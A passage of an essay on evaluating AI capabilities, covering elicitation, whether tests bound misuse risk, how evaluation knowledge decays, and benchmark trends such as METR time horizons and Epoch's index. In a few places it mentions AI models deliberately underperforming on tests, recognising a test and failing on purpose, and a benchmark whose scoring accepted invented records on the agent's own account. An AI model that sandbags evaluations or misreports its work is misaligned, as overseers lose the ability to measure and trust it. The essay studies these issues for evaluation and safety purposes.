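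METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. METR considers that OpenAI fully carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below them the model fell.

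METR also did not assess attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability, partly because they used simple scaffolds. Their study is still far better evidence than a test of only the released version, where a refusal can be mistaken for inability.

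### When elicitation can bound risk

Strong elicitation can set an upper bound on risk under certain conditions. Barnett and Thiergart, who deny that tests can bound a model's full abilities, accept in principle that tests could rule out misuse. To do this, a tester needs to know only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do.

Let A be the set of methods and budgets available to attackers, and T the set that the tester has tried. If T includes everything in A, then

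the best score over A ≤ the best score over T.

If the tester's best result is harmless, the attackers' best result must be harmless too, provided the test represents the real attack well.

A developer testing for a dangerous ability has some advantages over attackers. It can test a version of the model that never refuses, fine-tune it for the dangerous task, and spend more on computing than most criminals can. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but not necessarily governments, whose methods are secret. Testers must also think of every kind of attack, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important ones.

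Outsiders may do better than a developer without having more money. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that they may have different intuitions about a model's strengths. T would then lack a method that A contains, and nobody would know until someone used it.

The argument weakens further over time because T stops growing when the test ends, while A grows with every new scaffold and every fall in prices. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test with the new methods and restrict the model if the results are worse. If the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can still repeat the test but can't recall the copies. The bound on gpt-oss-120b applies to the methods of August 2025, but people can keep using and modifying the model indefinitely.

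*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* accepts that this is a good argument for limiting access to a model. If a developer cannot establish the limits of what other people will get a model to do, keeping control of the weights at least lets the developer respond.

The argument also covers only misuse by people. If a model pursued aims of its own, A would include any method the model could find. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might use abilities its testers had missed, or might have deliberately underperformed during the test. Fine-tuning could expose some of these abilities, but not a new kind of attack for which no human can supply examples.

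### Failures that are far from success

A test score is a poor measure of how far a model is from succeeding, because one missing piece can cause most of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but new scaffolds raised those scores to 71% and 95% with the same weights. Whether a model that fails by a very wide margin is unlikely to succeed even with much better methods therefore depends on how the tester measures that margin.

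Separately testing each skill that a task requires does not fully solve the problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may narrowly fail every test and appear safe, then learn what it lacks from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

Claims about what AI in general cannot do are even less durable, because new models can overturn them as well as new methods. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3% at launch to 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Different models achieved these scores, so the rise does not show how quickly any one model could have improved that much with its weights unchanged.

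Training compute gives a more useful measure. Suppose the weakest models that can do a dangerous task took 1,000 times as much training compute as the model under test. AISI says that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. Even if two 20-fold gains multiplied fully, they would equal a 400-fold increase, which is still short of the 1,000-fold gap.

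How long a model would keep falling short depends on how fast new methods arrive. If they added a 5-fold gain every year, a 1,000-fold shortfall would last ln(1,000) ÷ ln(5), or about 4.3 years. With a 20-fold gain every year, it would last 2.3 years. A 10-fold shortfall would last about 17 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one.

These rates are invented, because nobody has established how fast new methods improve a fixed set of weights. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast future abilities, and such experiments could eventually provide a better estimate. But an average rate still wouldn't reliably predict progress on a single task, because a tool that supplies what the model lacks can close a huge gap at once, as a chess engine does for a model that cannot play chess.

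The shortfall must also be real. The password-locked models imitated much weaker models, so a tester who relied on prompts would have greatly overestimated how far the locked models were from success. Testers should fine-tune a model before claiming that it is years away from an ability.

A finding of inability is permanent only if the task itself sets the limit. For example, no scaffold will raise a model's chance of guessing a random six-digit code in three tries above three in a million. Even this limit applies only to guessing, since an agent might find the code in somebody's email.

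For most dangerous tasks there is no such proof, and the best substitute is evidence that the model falls far short of the threshold. An old, small model may well fall that far short, but companies mostly need an answer about their newest models. If a model is already close to a threshold, a single new scaffold may push it past.

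## The argument that evaluation knowledge cannot accumulate

If a single new scaffold can overturn a test result, many years of such results might not add up to much either. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A score describes one configuration at one date.
2. Decisions concern configurations that people will use later.
3. The later configurations differ from the tested one in ways that change what the model can do.
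4. Nobody can tell from earlier results how large the change will be.

Therefore, earlier results do not support later decisions, and collecting more of them does not help.

*A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) comes close to this conclusion. It treats weak evidence and rapid change as separate problems, because researchers can gradually learn about a poorly understood tool if the tool stays the same. It finds that generative AI has both problems, with change "too rapid for knowledge to solidify". It focuses mainly on new models and releases, but the argument's four premises apply even to a model whose weights never change.

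### What a score describes

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) takes a strict version of the first premise, that findings reliably apply only to the specific runs of the specific models that researchers tested. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further and treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context. Its example is Otto, who finds his way more often with his notebook than without it.

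The premise is true, but it does not limit what people can infer from a score, because a measurement can be evidence about things it does not describe. A doctor who reads a temperature of 40°C at 9 a.m. has good reason to expect a fever at 10. Likewise, a genuine success on an evaluation sets a lasting minimum for what people can get the weights to do.

### Products that stay the same

*Knowledge Decays*, a paper on social science in the internet age, says a finding has temporal validity if it still holds in a later setting. Any decision about the future needs findings with temporal validity, which is easiest to get when nobody changes the configuration. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort letters. It stores the weights on its own computers and fixes the scaffold, prompts and token budget. Next year's letters will go through the same configuration it tested, so the second premise fails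 here.

The letters may change even though the insurer's product is frozen. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) grouped benchmark questions by the year of their source material. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers but better at answering questions about newer news articles. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's gave an error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. So the insurer should test its product on recent letters now and then.

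A customer who uses a model through a company's service cannot freeze it, because the company may update the model or the software around it. Freezing also doesn't help a developer that publishes a model's weights, because other people will decide how to configure it later. The premise therefore fails for many product decisions but holds for most decisions about releasing a model.

### Changes that make little difference

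New methods do not always change what a model can do. A new scaffold greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but Claude Code did no better than a basic loop in METR's comparison, and larger budgets added almost nothing on HealthBench. Gringras also found that scaffolds caused no significant drop on factual questions about AI.

Some findings are about a function that a product keeps when its software changes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that a tutoring product may keep giving pupils diagnostic feedback even as its model and interface change quickly. Evidence that such feedback helps pupils may therefore still apply to later versions of the product.

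Accepting that the third premise holds unevenly creates a problem for the argument as a whole. People know that scaffolds matter little for some tasks and a lot for others only because they compared earlier results, so they have already learned something from those results about how large the next change might be.

### Whether anyone can predict the change

The fourth premise is an empirical claim, so an experiment could refute it. Researchers would use all the results up to some date to predict how much a set of weights will gain from methods invented later. They would publish the predictions, test the weights with the new methods once those existed, and compare their errors with the errors from always predicting no gain. If their predictions were clearly better across many models and kinds of task, the premise would be false.

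Suppose evaluators predict gains of 4, 10, 2 and 20 points, and the actual gains are 5, 8, 3 and 45. Their average error is 7.25 points, compared with 15.25 for someone who predicts no gain each time. That counts against the premise, but they still underestimated the largest gain by 25 points, and that is the gain a company worried about dangerous abilities most needs to foresee.

Some existing work suggests that the premise is too strong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used profiles of models' abilities to predict results on new tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used existing benchmark results to help estimate the value of chain of thought.

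The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. A single score may not show how fast reachable capability is rising, but several scores taken at different times, for the same weights on the same tasks, can be used to measure it.

### Three kinds of lasting knowledge

What accumulates from testing could be dated facts, relations between quantities, or methods.

A dated fact has the form "on this date, this configuration got this score on these tasks". If it is true, no later scaffold can make it false. It must include the configuration, though. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model with reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores differ because the testers used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues' public database keeps both. Nobody can alter a record once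 the database has accepted it, and contributors deal with errors by adding a correction or retraction.

A fact that stays true may still be useless for a decision. Suppose a company will restrict a model if it can solve at least half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model scored 20% in January. By December, that score shows only that the model can be made to solve at least 20% of the tasks. The true figure could be above or below 50%, so the company cannot decide from the score alone. A genuine score of 60% in January would have settled the question.

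A relation connects quantities, such as token budget and success rate. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points on its hacking exercises, which lets a tester estimate the result at an untried budget. A method is a way of finding something out, such as fine-tuning a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, and it can work on models that did not exist when it was invented. Relations and methods are more useful than old scores for new decisions, but neither is guaranteed to last, as a dated fact is.

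### Psychology's decaying generalisations

Psychologists argued about a similar problem in the 1970s. Cronbach (1975), in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, reviewed research on how a treatment's effect depends on the person who receives it. For example, a teaching method may help some pupils and hold others back. Hogarth (1985), in *Why Bother with Experiments?*, quotes the article's best-known claim, "Generalizations decay." A conclusion describes the situation well at first, explains less later, and in the end is "only valid as history". Cronbach thought that this happens faster in systems more open to outside influences, so statements about social behaviour usually have a much shorter half-life than statements about atoms.

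Cronbach advised researchers to study each setting closely, record the conditions they had not controlled, and generalise late. Hogarth thought early generalisations are also useful, as working hypotheses. For example, "matches make flames" is a good starting point even though a match lights only where there is oxygen.

Cronbach's point about treatments applies directly to scaffolds, since Gringras found that the same one can lower one model's safety score and raise another's.

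The idea of a half-life applies less well to AI evaluations. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses an exponential curve to approximate how the evidence for a decision loses value over time, with a different rate for each system and a threshold below which the system needs recertification. If evidence lost half its value every year and the threshold were a quarter of the starting value, the system would need a new test after two years. But the ability people can get from fixed weights often rises in jumps, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a recent result can be as unreliable as an old one.

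AI testers also have an advantage that Cronbach lacked. Anyone who has kept a model's weights can test the model again as it was, which nobody can do with the pupils of 1975.

Gergen (1973) argued in *Social Psychology As History* that findings about people also expire because publishing them can change how people behave. Readers who learn that most people conform may make a point of not conforming. Gergen's *Social Psychology as Social Construction* describes an early experiment in which students rated themselves more highly after an interviewer subtly agreed with their positive remarks. The feedback had little effect on students who believed the interviewer was only practising a technique. The result therefore depended on how students interpreted the feedback, and such interpretations change with the culture.

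Publishing AI test results has a similar effect, because developers then train models for the benchmark and engineers build scaffolds for it. If a model's weights are fixed, though, publication can affect its later scores only through what people build around it or what it can look up during a test.

*Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"* tentatively proposes that the processes behind social behaviour may be fairly stable, even though they operate in endlessly varied conditions. Gergen considered this the most powerful objection to his argument, but answered that psychologists can identify such hidden processes only by assuming a theory of them. The objection works better for AI, because a model's weights stay the same and anyone with a copy can run them under new conditions.

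Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, argued that theories become untestable if people keep adding conditions to them. The same applies to claims about AI. "The model cannot do this" can become "not without a better scaffold" and then "not without ten times the tokens", until no result would count against the claim. A tester can prevent this by naming the methods and budgets before the test.

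### Economic relations that shift with policy

A relation can look solid for years and fail as soon as a government relies on it. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why. Economists were fitting equations to past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. In general form, their models were

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from the data and treat as fixed. Lucas objected that θ depends on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes.

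One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, which links high inflation to high output or low unemployment. In a simplified form of Lucas's model,

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose people expect 2% inflation and a is 0.5. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. The data then seem to show that a permanent move to 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. But once people expect 6%, the term in brackets is zero and the gain disappears.

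A capability curve can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example with invented scores, using ten times as many tokens added 15 points with the code interpreter and 50 with the planning scaffold. A tester who assumed the gain with the code interpreter would hold for later scaffolds would have underestimated the gain with the planning scaffold by 35 points. Lucas accepted that economists could make good short-term forecasts, especially if they kept adjusting θ to recent data. Likewise, a capability curve is a reasonable guide to what a model will do next month with the same scaffold.

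Lucas's remedy was to estimate how θ changes with policy. Similarly, an AI tester could measure the curve with several scaffolds and work out what makes it steeper. However, *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own approach is open to the same criticism. In AI testing, a pattern found across five old scaffolds may not hold for a sixth that works on a different principle.

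Economic relations change because people anticipate policy, whereas the curve for an AI model with fixed weights usually changes because someone has altered the software around it. (A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose would be an exception.) This difference makes the AI tester's job easier, since a laboratory can switch scaffolds and rerun the test, while economists can rarely experiment with national policy.

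### Thermometers without a standard

The development of the thermometer is a more encouraging precedent. Checking a thermometer requires knowing the temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists solved this circular problem.

NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that thermometer makers each used their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Scientists needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Even boiling water was not obviously one. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that scientists first had to learn how to make water boil at a steady temperature, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to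 bring order to the subject. Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

AI testers face a similar circular problem, because they judge an elicitation method by how much ability it brings out, but need elicitation to find out how much ability there is. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using password-locked models to find methods that work, then applying those methods to ordinary models.

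The comparison with thermometry breaks down because the best score people can get from a set of weights rises while they are learning to measure it. Pure water at a given pressure still boils at the same temperature as it did in 1776. However, the same weights in the same configuration should keep getting about the same score on the same tasks. A tester who keeps the weights, configuration and tasks has a fixed point for checking the equipment, but not for measuring the model's full ability.

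### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories run identical tests on the same new models every January from 2027 to 2032. The first keeps only its scores. The second also keeps the model weights, tasks, scaffolds and logs of everything each model wrote and did. In 2027, one of the models solves 20 of 100 tasks.

Five years later, the first laboratory knows that these weights could solve about 20 of the tasks, but not which ones. It cannot check whether the model copied any of the answers. It also has a chart of scores that rise from year to year, but each score comes from a different model, so the chart does not show how much any one model would have improved with better methods.

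The second laboratory reruns the old configuration and gets about 20 again, so its equipment still works. It then puts the 2027 weights in a scaffold from 2032, and they solve 55 tasks. The old logs show what went wrong in the 80 original failures:

| Cause of the failure in 2027 | Tasks | Solved with the 2032 scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens | 30 | 18 |
| A tool stopped working | 20 | 15 |
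| Followed a bad plan | 30 | 2 |

The laboratory can now test whether its other models follow the same pattern, in which better scaffolds fix most failures caused by short budgets and broken tools but few caused by bad plans. It can use the old logs to predict each model's gain before running the new scaffold, then compare the prediction with the result. This version of the experiment could refute the fourth premise, and the first laboratory has no way to run it.

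Logs can also show changes in a model's answers that leave its total score the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports that Gemini classified 7 of 12 maths tasks correctly both before and after an update, although its answers on individual tasks had changed. Twelve tasks are very few, and some of the difference may be chance, but a laboratory with only the totals would not have noticed it.

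Outsiders cannot keep the weights of a closed model, so for many leading models only the developer could be the second laboratory. Outsiders can still keep their own logs, and the format that Batzner and colleagues designed can store prompts, outputs and records of tool use. But even a complete archive would not let evaluators predict what people will invent next. If someone builds a scaffold in 2033 that is much better at planning, the old model might solve many of the 28 tasks it still fails because of bad plans, even though five years of logs would have led evaluators to expect it to keep failing.

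## Whether rankings, scales and trends outlast single scores

Rankings can outlast the scores they are based on, but only if new methods help different models about equally. If a new scaffold adds ten points to every model's result, the old scores are out of date, but the ranking and the gaps between models are unchanged. Evaluators could then learn something lasting from scores that expire quickly, which would count against the argument that evaluation knowledge cannot accumulate.

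### Rankings

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, looked for a way to rank agents correctly with fewer tasks. The study defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, and its data came from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga used each agent's results on some of the tasks to predict its score on the whole benchmark, then checked how accurate the predicted scores were and whether they ranked the agents correctly.

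Predictions can rank agents correctly and still get their scores wrong. Suppose four agents score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the predictions are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Rank correlation runs from −1 for an exactly reversed order to 1 for an exactly correct one, so here it is 1. But every prediction is 20 points too high. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total from guessing the average score for every agent. Here it is only 1 − 1,600/2,000, or 0.2.

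Ndzomga found the same pattern in real results:

| What the method had to predict | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, from all the others | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents in a scaffold missing from the data | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents, from the rest | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the ways Ndzomga tried, the figures for an unfamiliar scaffold are 0.87 for the order and 0.50 for the scores, so the order still holds up much better. The most dependable way was to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish agents from one another.

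Each prediction used the agent's own results, in its own scaffold, on part of the benchmark. The study therefore shows that a short test can replace a long one even when the scaffold is new. Someone relying on last year's ranking needs to know whether one model will stay ahead of another when both move to a different scaffold, which the study does not show.

The evidence on that question is less encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3 in both of ARC Prize's setups, by 20.5 points in the standard one but only 2.5 in the adapted one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran models on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, using the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. The choice of scaffold changed the ranking and moved one model's score by as much as 26.7 points.

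A scaffold can also hide the differences between models completely. ComtradeBench asks an agent to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean table. Its original scaffold did all of this automatically, so Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty. It checked the format of the table and the agent's own account of its work, so an invented set of records scored the same as the correct one.

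Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then had the models do the work themselves and compared the resulting tables with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored zero. In a smaller experiment with seven models, the differences appeared only when the researchers changed both the scaffold and the scoring. The new ranking also depended on how they summarised repeated runs. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score but scored zero in its worst run, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787.

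### A common scale for different tests

A ranking shows which model is ahead but not by how much, and it usually covers only models that took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, using an approach that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

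C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
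| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, and another only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. In the table, these scores correspond to capabilities of 140 and 150, so the second model rates 10 points higher even though the two share no test. They can be compared because other models have taken both benchmarks, and those models' scores show how the benchmarks' difficulties compare. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

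Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on software repair, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A single number therefore leaves out the strengths that developers train for. Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption behind the single number is false but consider it useful.

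The assumption causes a further problem when people find better ways to run the same weights. The formula has one C per model and no term for the scaffold, tools or token budget. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so one model's C can combine results from several configurations. Many scores also come from external leaderboards, which often use different scaffolds for different models.

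Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%. That score implies an ECI of 150, while the model's other scores still imply 140. The fitted ECI will fall between the two. If everyone adopts the scaffold, the fit may instead lower ARC-AGI's estimated difficulty.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's place on the scale can also shift without any new results for that model, because each new result changes the whole fit. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. New scores and changes to the method could both have contributed. The margins of error already allowed for either order, since the earlier estimate for GPT-5.2 ran from 149 to 157.

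Stability is not always a good sign, either. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a single main factor extracted from many benchmark scores often just reflects model size. A better scaffold doesn't change a model's size, so an index that mostly measured size would stay very stable for a given model but miss the improvements that make old test results unreliable.

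### How the index's trend broke

The index also shows a trend in the best models' scores. Among models that do not reason at length before answering, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. A forecaster who added 6 points a year would have expected a score of 142 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month. The forecast would have been about 20 points too low, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

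The exact timing of the speedup is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that growth in its own index became 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in its index, so future agreement between the two will be weaker evidence than it looks.

### METR's time horizons

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It either times human experts on a task or estimates how long they would need. The curve METR uses can be written as

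chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve, where β is 0.5, it is only 7.5 minutes.

In its original data, METR found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the measurements, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, for a total of 228. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with an open-source program called Inspect. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed a different scaffold.

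METR's time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 4.6 hours at the old rate and about 6.9 at the new one. The ranking was more stable. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models side by side, and the order of the models is the same in both.

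METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software. It ran several models under both programs to check. These are the estimates for o3, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon under either program. Switching programs lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Both differences are well within the horizons' margins of error, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old tasks under the old program, Vivaria. METR also ran the new tasks on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 under Vivaria before the model became unavailable. GPT-4's horizon still fell by 35%, so the change of program cannot explain that drop.

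METR thinks the new set of tasks is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revised trend therefore measures something slightly different from the original. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. That margin allows for a completely new set of tasks, though, and most of METR's tasks stayed the same.

### A correction and a limit

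Two months later the estimates changed again, this time without any new runs. METR had been fitting its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. On 3 March 2026 it removed the penalty, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Older models changed less because their horizons lie in the middle of METR's range of tasks, where METR has plenty of data to determine the curve.

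When the curve is flat, better results on short tasks can lower a top model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The new curve started higher but dropped more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

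Opus 4.6's horizon also depended heavily on a few tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public reduced the horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because the model did very well on some research-engineering tasks among them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. The January revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend is therefore least certain for the most capable models, and a larger token budget can make it even steeper.

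### Training compute and the best attainable score

If the best score people can get from a model depended mainly on how much compute went into its initial training, evaluators could estimate it for models they had never tested. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied this with thousands of open-weight models, many of them fine-tuned versions of the same base models. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fail to exceed. They call this line a capability boundary, and used the 98% level because the very highest scores are often outliers. The boundary has the form

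boundary = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. It starts near y₀, rises with compute, and levels off at y₀ + L.

The researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last three of which were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. If the boundary still holds, 98% of the later models should score at or below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning.

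This standard is looser than it sounds, because an error of −2 points means that 4% of the new models beat the boundary, twice as many as expected. But a second measure, which also accounts for how far scores are from the boundary, was stable on the same four benchmarks. The researchers then tested about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries were still above nearly all of the best scores, and the main exceptions were in mathematics.

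On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the boundary kept rising. The best attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro increase is consistent with the finding that the boundary on that test is stable, because developers can train a model of the same size with much more compute.

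Fine-tuning probably explains the difference between the benchmarks. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so fine-tuning has little to add, but they start well below it on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The IFEval boundary also shifted, though less than the boundary for MATH Level 5.

Of the relations in this section, this one comes closest to reachable capability, since it describes the best results people can get by further training base models. But every model went through the same testing pipeline, so the boundaries do not include what better scaffolds and tools would add. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training could raise the boundaries without more compute.

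### Predicting ability from old transcripts

Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish the models, but transcripts of how each model solved each task still may. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. In each test, they took the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved and treated them as a benchmark that had become too easy. They used the new models' correct solutions to these tasks to predict how well the same models would do on the harder tasks. In the best method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which came from the more capable model. Older models with known abilities served as reference points.

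For 16 models released between July 2025 and June 2026, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average rating of the older ones had an error of 1.37. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly, and a fairer one would add the usual half-year improvement to the average. Still, the judge saw only correct answers, so the way the models reached them must contain some evidence of ability.

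The experiment also suggests that the models' reasoning is worth keeping in the transcripts, because removing it made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the records of tool use had a similar effect in cybersecurity but almost none in coding. Companies usually hide the reasoning of their closed models, so outsiders lose much of this information. Even so, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tested on coding, using transcripts without the reasoning.

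The method failed badly on the first widely available reasoning models. With models from late 2024 as reference points, its average error in maths was 0.24 for three ordinary models released in early 2025 and 6.20 for five reasoning models released in the same months. It underestimated all five. Deleting the reasoning from their transcripts only reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained at most part of the error, and the same style of solution no longer indicated the same level of ability.

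Over the whole period from early 2024, the method was no better than the baseline in four of the ten tests in maths and science. It did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity, but the tests in those fields began only in late 2025, after the change to reasoning models.

### What kind of change breaks a relation

These relations held up fairly well under gradual change. On TerminalBench, small sets of tasks still ranked agents well over three and a half months in which developers added 17 new types of scaffold. Four of the six compute boundaries stayed stable from one quarter to the next, and they remained a good upper limit for models released up to a year after the leaderboard closed.

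The worst failures came when developers began training models to reason at length. That change more than doubled the growth rate of Epoch AI's index, made the transcript judge unreliable, and may explain much of the movement in the mathematics boundary. METR's trend shifted because METR changed its tasks and corrected its analysis. Rankings were vulnerable to scaffolds that help some models more than others or do their work for them.

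A new training method does not affect weights that are already fixed, but a new kind of scaffold could cause a similar jump in what a model with those weights can do, as one did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. None of these studies followed the same weights through a series of new scaffolds, so they don't show whether anyone can predict such a jump.

A relation has an advantage over a single score because evaluators can check it against each new result and notice when it stops working. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. Too many new models scoring above the line would suggest that a compute boundary no longer holds. Both checks can detect a failure only after somebody has built and tested the better system.

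## Safety margins, retesting and dated reports

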